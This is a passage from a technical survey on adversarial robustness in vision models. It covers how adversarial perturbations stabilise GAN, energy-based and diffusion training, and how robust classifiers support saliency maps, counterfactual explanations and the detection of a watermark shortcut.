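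Training a new robust model for this purpose is much harder to justify. Salman and colleagues used three attack steps per update, which requires about four times as many passes through the network as standard training. The gain they found is also not established for the larger pretrained models now in common use. In Ngnawé and colleagues' ConvNeXt results with the gradual schedule, the robust version had lower clean accuracy than the standard one on both Caltech-256 and Cars, which is a reason to doubt that the gain carries over. But they used adversarial fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning might give a different result.

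The case for starting from a robust model is stronger when the new model has to resist perturbations. If a suitable robust model exists, the designer should start from it, fine-tune it adversarially and consider adapters before training every weight. FGSM is a reasonable way to save time at perturbation budgets up to 8/255, provided the designer checks the result with a stronger attack. If only a standard model is available, raising the budget gradually is far safer than using the full budget from the start. An organisation that plans to adapt one model to many security-sensitive tasks could recover the cost of robust pretraining, but each task would still need its own adversarial fine-tuning.

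## Using adversarial perturbations to train image generators

Several image generation methods depend on a network's input gradient, which shows how to change an image to make it look more convincing. If tiny, meaningless changes can fool the network, its gradient will point towards them. Researchers have therefore used adversarial perturbations during training to make these networks more robust, and have since applied the same idea to diffusion models.

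### A contest between two networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that researchers train together. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives either a real photograph x or a generated image, and outputs the probability that the image is real. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, set out the original objective, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It gives each network a loss:

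discriminator's loss = −(average of ln D(x)) − (average of ln(1 − D(G(z))))

generator's loss = average of ln(1 − D(G(z)))

Suppose the discriminator gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 and a generated image 0.3. Its loss is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58, and the generator's loss is −0.36. If the generator improves until its image receives 0.5, its loss falls to −0.69, while the discriminator's rises to 0.92. Training alternates gradient steps between the two networks.

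The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to the contest between the generator and the discriminator, not to perturbed inputs. An ordinary GAN trains on unaltered photographs and the generator's output.

In theory, if the discriminator were always optimal, each generator step would reduce a well-defined distance between the distributions of real and generated images. Munk and colleagues point out that the discriminator is essentially never optimal in practice, because it gets only a few updates between generator steps, and that this makes the generator's gradients worse. GAN training is often unstable. In a common failure called mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

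### Scoring the images

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers pass many real and generated images through Inception, a trained image classifier, and record its features for each image. They then compare the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of the real images (r) with those of the generated images (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖₂² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

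With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5 on generated ones, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A lower FID is better. Poor images raise it, and so does too little variety among good ones.

FIDs from different papers are hard to compare because the score depends on which reference images are used and how many. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reports that one generator of bedroom pictures has an FID of 27.26 against 50,000 training images and 86.10 against 10,000 test images. An older measure, the inception score, uses only the generated images. It is higher when Inception classifies each image with confidence and the images spread over many classes.

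### How a fragile discriminator misleads the generator

The generator never sees a photograph. It learns only from the discriminator's input gradient, which the chain rule carries back into the generator's weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, work out what one update does to a generated image. With J for the derivative of the image with respect to the generator's weights, and η for the learning rate,

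change in the image ≈ −η × J Jᵀ × (gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the image)

An attacker who wanted the discriminator to accept a fake image would compute the same gradient. The factor J Jᵀ makes the two procedures differ somewhat, because the generator can change its images only in ways its weights allow. But if the gradient consists mostly of noise-like patterns that fool the discriminator, it contains little information about how real photographs look.

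Ordinary discriminators are easy to fool. One that Liu and colleagues tested recognised 98% of real images, but only 50% after an FGSM perturbation of 1/255. Li and colleagues looked for generated images that the discriminator classified differently from a close neighbour made by the same generator. On CIFAR-10, such images made up a large and fluctuating share of the output of several kinds of GAN, so the generators make adversarial examples without anyone intending it.

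Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, argue that this fragility also slows training. Let L_D be a bound on how fast the discriminator's output can change with the image, and L_G a bound on how fast the image can change with the generator's weights. Then

change in D(G(z)) ≤ L_D × L_G × (size of the change in the weights)

D must rise by about 1 for a rejected image to be accepted. If L_G is 1 and L_D is 100, a weight change of 0.01 could be enough, but if L_D is 2, the weights must change by at least 0.5. A generator can therefore fool a fragile discriminator with negligible changes to its weights. The discriminator then learns to reject those patterns, the generator finds others, and the pictures hardly improve. The inequality gives only the minimum size of the weight change and does not show that a larger change makes a better picture, so the case for robust discriminators depends on experiments.

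### Perturbing the real images: AS-GAN

Liu and colleagues observe that an ordinary GAN already includes a weak form of adversarial training on generated images. Each generator step slightly alters the images in a direction that fools the current discriminator, and the discriminator then trains on images from the altered generator. Real images get no such treatment. Their method, AS-GAN, adds it in four steps:

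1. Update the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images.
2. Use the input gradient from that update to perturb the real images with FGSM, so that the discriminator finds them less real. The default budget is 1/255.
3. Update the discriminator again, with the perturbed photographs still labelled as real.
4. Update the generator in the usual way.

The table gives FIDs for DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015, and for a design that uses residual networks. The face and bedroom pictures were 64 × 64 pixels. Spectral normalisation, which appears in the last two rows, limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights.

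| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) | LSUN (bedrooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 28.05 | 28.60 | 20.45 | 25.36 |
| DCGAN with AS-GAN | 25.50 | 26.54 | 10.90 | 18.08 |
| Residual | 22.92 | 25.63 | 25.72 | 175.70 |
| Residual with AS-GAN | 21.84 | 25.38 | 11.71 | 45.96 |
| DCGAN with AS-GAN and spectral normalisation | 24.50 | 25.40 | 10.60 | 21.84 |
| Residual with AS-GAN and spectral normalisation | 22.26 | 23.60 | 5.88 | 8.00 |

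AS-GAN improved FID in every comparison that used the same network, but the size of the improvement varied widely. An FID of 175.70 means that training failed, so the drop to 45.96 is stronger evidence that AS-GAN stabilizes training than that it improves a GAN that already works. On the CIFAR datasets, where the ordinary GANs trained successfully, AS-GAN lowered FID by between 0.25 and 2.55.

Two control experiments support the explanation. Updating the discriminator twice on the same real images, without a perturbation, gave about the same FID as the ordinary GAN. Replacing the gradient with Gaussian noise made the FID slightly worse than the ordinary GAN's. The benefit therefore comes from the direction of the perturbation, not from extra training or noise in general.

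Random noise can help a GAN for a different reason. When the distributions of real and generated images do not overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly, its gradient is zero around the generated images, and the generator stops learning. Jenni and Favaro (2019), in *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise*, add noise to both kinds of image, which spreads out the distributions until they overlap. When Jenni and Favaro showed the discriminator only noisy images, the generator learned to produce noisy images, so their method uses clean and noisy versions together. They prove that the ideal generator still matches the distribution of real images exactly. Training takes 1.5 to 2 times as long because the batches are doubled, but mixing clean and noisy images within batches of the original size avoids this.

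AS-GAN needs less computation. One pass through the training images took 26.40 seconds, 33% more than the ordinary DCGAN's 19.83 seconds, although Liu and colleagues put the increase at about 25%. Perturbing the generated images as well raised the time to 30.58 seconds and improved the FID only from 26.54 to 26.24. A four-step PGD attack took 42.10 seconds and improved the CIFAR-10 score from 25.50 to 24.99.

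On CIFAR-10, perturbation budgets from 0.5/255 to 3/255 gave better scores than the ordinary GAN, but a larger budget gave worse scores because the discriminator was learning to accept visibly damaged photographs as real. Liu and colleagues recommend starting training without perturbations, while the discriminator is still weak.

### A moving target: Direct Adversarial Training

An attack on a classifier aims at a fixed label, but the right output for a discriminator changes during training. At first it should separate real images from generated ones clearly. If the generator ever became perfect, the best discriminator would give every image a probability of 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore aim each perturbation at the discriminator's current average output for the opposite kind of image. With s(x) for the discriminator's score, and s_r and s_g for its average scores on the real and generated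 images in the batch, the perturbations are

for a real image: −epsilon × gradient of |s(x) − s_g|

for a generated image: −epsilon × gradient of |s(x) − s_r|

Suppose the discriminator's average scores are 0.9 for real images and 0.2 for generated ones. The method perturbs a real image that scores 0.8 to move its score toward 0.2, and a generated image that scores 0.3 to move its score toward 0.9. It uses the full gradient, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so larger gradients produce larger perturbations. The discriminator trains only on perturbed images, while the generator's updates use unperturbed ones.

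This method, Direct Adversarial Training (DAT), made the discriminator harder to fool. On MNIST, it raised the average number of steps a PGD attack needed to change the discriminator's answer from 3.2 to 37.36 on generated images and from 3.88 to 7.44 on real ones.

Where the perturbation enters matters a great deal. The next table gives FIDs on CIFAR-10 for SNGAN, a GAN that already uses spectral normalisation.

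| Images perturbed | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 19.75 |
| Real images, in the discriminator's step | 19.48 |
| Generated images, in the discriminator's step | 19.64 |
| Both, in the discriminator's step | 17.93 |
| Generated images, in the generator's step | 309 |
| Both in the discriminator's step, generated ones in the generator's step | 292 |

An FID near 300 means the generator learned nothing useful. Li and colleagues attribute this to a broken gradient, since the generator needs accurate information about its own images.

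The small effect of perturbing only one kind of image seems to contradict the AS-GAN results, where perturbing real images alone gave most of the benefit. One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that DAT doesn't show the discriminator clean copies of the images it perturbs. If only the real images are perturbed, the discriminator can use the perturbation to recognise them, much as a classifier can infer the label from an FGSM pattern. AS-GAN also trains on the clean real images, which would make that shortcut less useful.

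### The resemblance to a gradient penalty

Several older methods stabilise GANs by penalising the discriminator for having a steep gradient, and the first-order formula for attacks shows that perturbations have a similar effect. An l_infinity perturbation of size epsilon can lower a function by about epsilon times the l_1 norm of its gradient. For a real image in AS-GAN, this gives

ln D(x′) ≈ ln D(x) − epsilon × ‖gradient of ln D(x)‖₁

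Suppose D(x) is 0.9 and the gradient of ln D has an l_1 norm of 50. A perturbation with epsilon = 1/255 lowers ln D from −0.105 to −0.301, which lowers D to 0.74. Training raises ln D at the perturbed image, so it has to raise D at the photograph or flatten the gradient there. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves more generally that, for one-step attacks, training on the perturbed input is equivalent to adding a gradient penalty, apart from terms of order epsilon².

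In DAT, the perturbation follows the gradient itself, so the penalty depends on the squared l_2 norm. For a real image that scores above the average generated one,

s(x′) ≈ s(x) − epsilon × ‖gradient of s(x)‖₂²

If the photograph scores below that average, the discriminator has misclassified it, and the minus sign becomes a plus. Training then rewards a steep gradient at that image, which Li and colleagues say helps the discriminator correct its mistake.

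The best-known gradient penalty comes from a different theory. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unrestricted score f(x). The difference between the average scores of real and generated images then measures the distance between the two distributions, provided that f is the best function whose score never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. To enforce this limit, WGAN-GP adds a penalty to the loss,

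λ × (‖gradient of f‖₂ − 1)²

at random points between real and generated images. This penalty pulls the slope towards 1, while AS-GAN and DAT mostly pull it towards 0, and at different images. The penalty also requires second derivatives, because training has to differentiate a gradient. It raised the time per pass in Liu and colleagues' test from 19.83 to 31.57 seconds, more than AS-GAN did.

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, instead penalises the change in score between two actual points. For an image x and a perturbation r, the penalty is

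λ × max(0, |f(x + r) − f(x)| / ‖r‖₂ − 1)²

Earlier researchers had tried this penalty with random pairs of points, but it worked only on toy datasets. Terjék argues that random pairs rarely reveal the steepest slope. For example, if f changes by 0.9 over a well-chosen perturbation of length 0.5, the ratio is 1.8 and the penalty is 0.64λ. A random perturbation of the same length might change f by only 0.02, giving a ratio of 0.04 and no penalty.

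To find a suitable r, the method starts with a tiny random perturbation and computes the gradient of the change in score with respect to it. It then moves from the image along that gradient by a random distance, to check the slope at different scales. One gradient step was enough to make the penalty practical, with about the same running time as WGAN-GP. Terjék reports the best scores on CIFAR-10 at the time, apart from GANs that grow their resolution during training, and competitive results on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of larger face images.

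The designer can spot problems with the method by counting the perturbations in each batch for which the ratio exceeds the limit. If nearly all exceed it, the penalty is too weak or the limit too strict. If almost none do, the penalty is too strong, or the search is failing to find violations and needs more steps or different distances.

Perturbations and penalties are similar but not identical. Li and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 using the same networks and three GAN losses.

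| Method | Original loss | Least-squares loss | Wasserstein loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or perturbation | 30.20 | 25.20 | 29.43 |
| Penalty towards slope 1 (GP) | 27.80 | 24.40 | 26.03 |
| Penalty towards slope 0 | 29.76 | 28.67 | 43.06 |
| AS-GAN, real and generated images | 27.24 | 26.46 | 25.98 |
| DAT | 26.98 | 24.38 | 25.67 |

To first order, DAT acts as a penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero whenever the discriminator is right, yet an explicit penalty of this kind did much worse with the Wasserstein loss. The reward for wrongly judged images may explain the difference, as Li and colleagues believe, but the explicit penalty may also have been too strong. DAT beat the ordinary GP penalty by only 0.82, 0.02 and 0.36, so the choice between them matters less than using one of them.

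### Spectral normalisation and newer GANs

Spectral normalisation is the hardest alternative for these methods to beat, because it is simple and takes little computation. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value. No layer can then enlarge a change in its input, so the discriminator's slope is at most 1. In Liu and colleagues' test, spectral normalisation took 24.50 seconds per pass, slightly less than AS-GAN.

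AS-GAN does not clearly beat spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues quote an FID of 25.5 for spectral normalisation with a standard convolutional network, the same as AS-GAN achieved with DCGAN. Combining the two methods lowered the score to 24.50. The best results in their table, 5.88 on faces and 8.00 on bedrooms, also combine them, but Liu and colleagues do not report results for the same residual network with spectral normalisation alone, so it is unclear how much the perturbations contributed.

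Rob-GAN provides more favourable evidence. Liu and Hsieh perturb the real images with PGD and use a discriminator that also predicts each image's class. Without perturbations, this type of GAN had a far lower inception score than one with spectral normalisation, but adding them brought its score level or higher, including on ImageNet-143, a set of 143 ImageNet classes. They also report that training converged three to seven times faster, though the saving in hours will be smaller if they counted updates, because PGD needs several extra passes for every batch. The discriminator also became a more robust classifier, since the generated images served as extra training data. In one CIFAR-10 test, this raised accuracy under a strong attack from 29.6% to 36.4%.

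Li and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by adding DAT to three GANs that already used spectral normalisation. Each cell gives the FID without and with DAT.

| GAN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 (objects) | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN (bedrooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 19.75, 17.93 | 23.70, 21.09 | 42.62, 41.05 | 47.14, 43.40 | 27.26, 24.10 |
| SSGAN | 16.75, 15.34 | 22.43, 19.86 | 39.84, 35.64 | 40.83, 38.98 | 23.54, 20.43 |
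| InfoMaxGAN | 17.71, 17.69 | 21.36, 20.46 | 42.39, 40.77 | 41.81, 38.83 | 35.69, 34.21 |

DAT lowered the FID in all 15 cases, usually by 4% to 13%, even though Li and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the GANs without it. Perturbations therefore seem to provide a benefit that spectral normalisation doesn't, plausibly because spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope in the same way everywhere, while a perturbation acts on the images where the slope is steepest.

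These experiments don't show whether DAT would also improve a GAN from 2025 or 2026. The baselines date from 2020 or earlier, and the images in Li and colleagues' tests were at most 64 × 64 pixels. Newer GANs differ in architecture, size, training data and how they stabilise the discriminator, so the improvement of one to four points on SNGAN can't be used to predict theirs. Anyone who wants to use DAT today would first need to test it on their chosen GAN with the existing penalty switched on.

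### Images from a robust classifier

A robust classifier can generate images without a separate generator. The procedure is a targeted attack with a very large budget, which starts from noise or a rough image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score of the desired class. Parts of a recognisable object appear when the classifier is robust, whereas the result from a standard classifier usually still looks like noise. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues synthesised images this way, using gradient ascent on a single robust classifier.

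Image quality depends heavily on the starting image. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of starting image with the same robust classifier, WEAT. Images built from the main directions of variation in the data led to an FID of 30.74 (lower is better), while the starting images that Jiang and colleagues used for their own models led to an FID of 177.92. Much of what looks like generative ability can therefore come from the starting image.

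A more principled approach treats the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns every image x an energy E(x) and makes low-energy images more probable:

E(x) = −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The scores z_1 to z_K are the classifier's ordinary outputs, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41. Adding 3 to each score lowers the energy to −5.41 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. Classification therefore doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, and an energy-based model uses that level to represent how typical an image is. Yin and colleagues' generative adversarial training also uses a robust classifier as an energy-based model.

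Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. To draw a sample, the method starts from a random image and repeatedly takes a small step down the energy gradient, adding a little noise each time. The constant Z is the same for every image, so it does not affect the gradient and the method does not have to compute it.

Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations raise an image's energy, but less so in robust models. The average energy difference between an image and its altered version was 10.18 for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, 5.93 for an early joint energy-based model (JEM), which learns to classify and generate together, and 1.46 after PGD training. Their method, EB-JDAT, reduces this difference directly. For each training image, it takes five steps to find a perturbation within 8/255 that raises the energy as much as possible,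 then updates the weights to lower that energy. It also uses ordinary energy-based training and a classification loss on the altered images.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++, a later version | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| Earlier joint model with the best FID | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| EB-JDAT, built on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
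| EB-JDAT, built on another joint model | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

EB-JDAT is much more robust than earlier joint models, but it loses some accuracy and its images are worse than those of the best earlier joint model, so robustness, accuracy and image quality still conflict. The robustness figures need some caution because the paper's summary gives 68.76% as the accuracy under AutoAttack, while the detailed results list that figure for 20-step PGD and 66.12% for AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues also did not test EB-JDAT against an attack designed for it.

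The main practical danger is collapse, in which an energy-based model suddenly stops learning. With the classification loss alone, a run collapsed at epoch 41 and had an FID of 173.53. Adding the energy-gap term prevented the collapse and lowered the FID to 42.57, and adding the ordinary energy-based training lowered it slightly more, to 39.67. Closing the gap between clean and altered images therefore accounted for most of the improvement in generation as well. Training the better version of EB-JDAT took about 67 hours on one GPU. Jiang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a million synthetic images would take about 1,438 hours on the same hardware.

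### Perturbing the inputs of a diffusion model

Diffusion models have no discriminator, but they have a weakness that perturbations can address. To make a training example, one takes an image x_0 and a random noise vector n and mixes them:

x_t = √a × x_0 + √(1 − a) × n

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. The network takes x_t as input and learns to predict n. When the model generates an image, however, every step after the first uses the network's own earlier output. That output contains errors that never occur in the training examples, and these can accumulate. They tend to be worse when the model takes fewer, larger steps.

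Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, prepare the network for these errors by training it on perturbed intermediate images. Nobody knows the exact error in advance, so they train against the most harmful small perturbation r. The correct answer changes too. For the network to recover the same x_0, it has to treat the perturbation as additional noise and predict

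n + r / √(1 − a)

For example, let a = 0.64, so that the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. A pixel with value 0.5 and noise 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If the perturbation adds 0.06, the network sees 1.06 and should predict noise of 1.1, since (1.06 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1.1. The training procedure is as follows:

1. Draw an image, a step t and a noise vector, and set r to zero.
2. Compute the squared error of the network's prediction at x_t + r.
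3. Use one backward pass to obtain two gradients. Move r a fixed distance in the direction that raises the error, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 three or five times, then draw new examples.

This is the "free" form of adversarial training described earlier for classifiers. A given number of weight updates takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that it was 2.6 times faster than a version using PGD and produced comparable or better images.

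They fine-tuned existing diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images. For comparison, they continued ordinary training for the same number of updates and tried an earlier method that adds random Gaussian perturbations. The table gives FIDs for one standard way of removing the noise, with 5, 10 or 50 steps per image.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10: 5 | 10 | 50 | ImageNet: 5 | 10 | 50 |
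|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.91 | 21.94 | 4.34 | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 |
| Random perturbations | 47.57 | 20.09 | 3.42 | 67.12 | 22.60 | 3.83 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 37.15 | 15.88 | 3.34 | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 |

Adversarial perturbations helped most on ImageNet with five steps, which fits the idea that large steps cause large errors. On CIFAR-10 with five steps, however, ordinary fine-tuning did equally well. The earlier method, which uses random perturbations, trains the network to predict the original noise n without correcting for r, so some of the improvement over it may come from the corrected target. Testing random perturbations with the corrected target would separate the two effects.

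Wang and colleagues also trained consistency models, which learn from a diffusion model to generate an image in one or a few steps. Their training relies on an estimate of the previous, less noisy image, and the perturbation stands in for the error in that estimate. For 512 × 512 pixel images generated from captions, adversarial training lowered the FID with eight steps from 12.62 to 10.68. A measure of how well the images matched their captions barely changed, from 30.47 to 30.53.

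Whether adversarial perturbations are worth using depends largely on how many steps the model takes to generate an image. A model limited to ten steps or fewer can improve a lot with almost no extra training computation. With 50 steps, random perturbations gave nearly the same FID as adversarial ones on CIFAR-10 and a slightly better FID on ImageNet.

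## Using robust models and perturbations to interpret a network

Adversarial attacks can also show what a network responds to, because they alter an image in the way that most changes the network's output. As with the image synthesis described earlier, these alterations usually look like noise for a standard network but like parts of objects for a robust one. Researchers have used this difference to study which pixels matter to a network's decision, what would change that decision, what a unit represents and which mistaken associations the network has learned.

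### Which pixels matter

A saliency map is a picture of how strongly a network's output depends on each pixel. The simplest kind shows the largest absolute value of the input gradient across each pixel's three colour channels, with larger values drawn brighter.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object. To display the gradients for colour photographs, they only clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest, whereas readable maps of standard networks had previously required more elaborate techniques. The comparison consists of example pictures, and they call it exploratory.

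A gradient measures how sensitive a score is to each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributes to the score. Suppose the score is 3x_1 + 0.5x_2, and an image has x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1. A gradient map rates the first pixel as six times as important as the second, although the second contributes the whole score of 0.5.

A gradient map also depends on which output the user differentiates. Adding the same function h(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of h to every class score's map. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore have completely different class-score maps. The gradient of the cross-entropy avoids this problem because it depends only on the probabilities.

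Following the gradient for many steps gives a clearer picture of what a network has learned than a gradient map does. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on ImageNet photographs with an l_2 budget of 40, although they had trained the robust network with a budget of only 1. A perturbation of length 40 changes each pixel value by about 26 grey levels on average. Photographs altered using the robust network often looked like members of another class, while those altered using the standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals.

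### What a layer or a unit represents

The next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 activations, which researchers call its representation, R(x). If the representation recorded what a person sees, two images with nearly the same representation would look alike. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by inversion, the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust training set. Starting from an image x_1, it matches the representation of a target image x_2:

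minimise ‖R(x_1 + r) − R(x_2)‖₂

With a standard network, the result usually still looked like x_1, even though its representation nearly matched that of x_2. With a robust network, the result looked like x_2, even when the researchers started from random noise or when x_2 belonged to a class absent from training.

They then limited the l_2 length of r. A small change to x_1 was enough to come close to the target's representation in the standard network, but the robust network required a change much larger than the training budget. This is stronger evidence than the pictures because it is a measured distance and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what an image shows. Inversion finds one of many images that share a representation, and it cannot recover an image exactly because the representation's 2,048 numbers cannot determine 150,528 pixel values.

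In feature visualisation, the user starts from a photograph or noise and changes the pixels to maximise a single unit's activation. On standard networks this tends to produce patterns without clear meaning, so researchers usually add a regulariser that favours natural-looking images. For example, they may shift and rotate the image at random during the search, smooth the gradient, or allow only images that a generator can produce. Engstrom and colleagues object that the user then cannot tell which parts of the image come from the network and which from the regulariser.

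In robust networks, maximising one unit without a regulariser produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most also contained the pattern. This second check is useful because it doesn't involve the optimisation. But people readily find themes in small collections of pictures, as the Carnegie Mellon presenter pointed out in 2014, so a blind test would be more convincing.

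The same procedure can add a feature to a photograph. The researchers changed the photograph only until the chosen unit was more active than every other unit in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs while preserving most of the original content.

Robust training itself favours features that people recognise, and Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a prior (an assumption built in beforehand). Unlike a regulariser applied while generating a picture, this prior shapes the network during training. The picture then reflects the trained network without needing a regulariser, but that network may use different features from a standard one.

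### What would change a decision

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for the model to decide differently. A doctor might want to know, for example, how an X-ray image would have to look for a classifier to give another diagnosis. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define the counterfactual image for a target class t as the solution of

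maximise p_t(z) subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ epsilon, with every value of z between 0 and 1

This is a targeted attack with a large perturbation budget. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it immediately produced very high confidence in the target class, but the only visible change was fine-grained noise. On robust networks, 500 steps of Auto-PGD added pointed ears for "cat", wheels for "car" and antlers for "deer". Such features appeared when the perturbation had an l_2 length of 1, which is about 4.6 grey levels per value.

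In a good counterfactual, the network should also become highly confident in the target class only once features of that class have appeared. Ordinary adversarial training does not ensure this, because it leaves the network too confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Augustin and colleagues add a second term to the training objective to correct this. For each such image, they search within an l_2 ball for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from equal probabilities for all classes, then train the network to predict equal probabilities on the perturbed image. They call the combined method RATIO.

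| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 budget 0.5 | Average confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

For ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the adversarially trained network and the RATIO network produced about equally good counterfactuals. RATIO's advantage was clearest on unrelated images, where the adversarially trained network was confident even without strong class features.

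The choice of norm affects where the changes appear. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that an l_2 budget altered the background of ImageNet photographs as well as the object, while an l_1 budget gave single pixels extreme colours. They chose p = 1.5 as a compromise. In the linear approximation, the size of the best change to entry i is proportional to |g_i|^(1/(p − 1)), where g_i is the gradient entry, unless the pixel reaches its limit. For gradient entries of size 3, 1 and 2, the ratio of changes is 3 : 1 : 2 for l_2 and 9 : 1 : 4 for p = 1.5, while l_1 changes only the first entry. Duhme and colleagues later also found their best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations at values of p near 1.5.

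PGD is unsuitable here because no efficient formula exists for projecting onto an l_1.5 ball. Boreiko and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method instead. At each step it finds the point s in the allowed set that would be best if the network were linear, and moves part of the way towards it:

new x = (1 − γ) × x + γ × s, with γ between 0 and 1

The new point lies on the line between two allowed points, so it never leaves the allowed set and needs no projection.

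Eighteen machine-learning researchers then rated counterfactuals made with a single robust network for 94 images. They could give each image any number of the three descriptions in the table.

| Description | l_1 | l_1.5 | l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

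The l_1.5 images were slightly more realistic and subtle than the l_2 images, and equally meaningful. Even so, in more than a third of the ratings, raters found no meaningful features. Boreiko and colleagues mention several possible reasons, such as a budget too small to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat, or a network that has not learned the right features.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets out requirements for counterfactuals that partly conflict with maximising confidence within a fixed budget. A counterfactual should lie just across the decision boundary, so that it contains only changes that affect the decision. It should ideally change one concept, and the user should make several different counterfactuals for each image to find all the features the model uses. Maximising confidence pushes the image far past the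 boundary and can change several features at once. The smallest budget that changes the label is therefore better for diagnosing a single decision, while a large budget is more useful for discovering what the network associates with a class.

### Finding mistaken associations

A network may recognise a class partly by something that merely tends to appear in its training photographs. Boreiko and colleagues used counterfactual images to find such an association, in four steps:

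1. Make counterfactuals towards one class from images of other classes, using a robust network.
2. Look for a feature that keeps appearing but does not belong to the class.
3. Check the training images of that class for the feature.
4. Add the real feature to test images and measure how the predictions change, including those of the standard model in use.

Counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", a green apple variety, kept showing shapes that resembled text. Almost none of the apple photographs in the training set contained ordinary text, but 90 of the 1,300 had a watermark, 53 of them from the company iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have such a large share of one watermark. The researchers then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test images. The robust network had correctly classified one picture of a bell pepper with 95% confidence, but after the watermark was added, it classified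 the picture as "Granny Smith" with 65% confidence.

The next table covers the whole test. Precision is the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of Granny Smith pictures that the network labels correctly. Each cell gives the result first without the watermark, then with it.

| Network | Accuracy on all classes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5%, 50.4% | 61.1%, 43.8% | 73.3%, 70.0% |
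| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0%, 62.3% | 90.3%, 53.2% | 93.3%, 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, standard | 86.6%, 84.1% | 90.3%, 68.3% | 93.3%, 93.3% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 pictures of Granny Smiths. In that case, the watermark raised the number of other objects labelled "Granny Smith" from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the standard ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet. If every class had 30 test pictures, the average class gained only about 2, 4 and 1 such errors, respectively. The watermark's association with apples is therefore real and much stronger than the general damage it causes. The effect is still small in absolute terms, because nearly all the watermarked pictures of other objects were not labelled "Granny Smith".

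The hypothesis came from the robust network, and the pasting test showed that it also held for two standard networks. EfficientNet's training data included a large private image collection as well as ImageNet. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that this collection contains the same watermarks, but the ImageNet photographs alone could have created the association.

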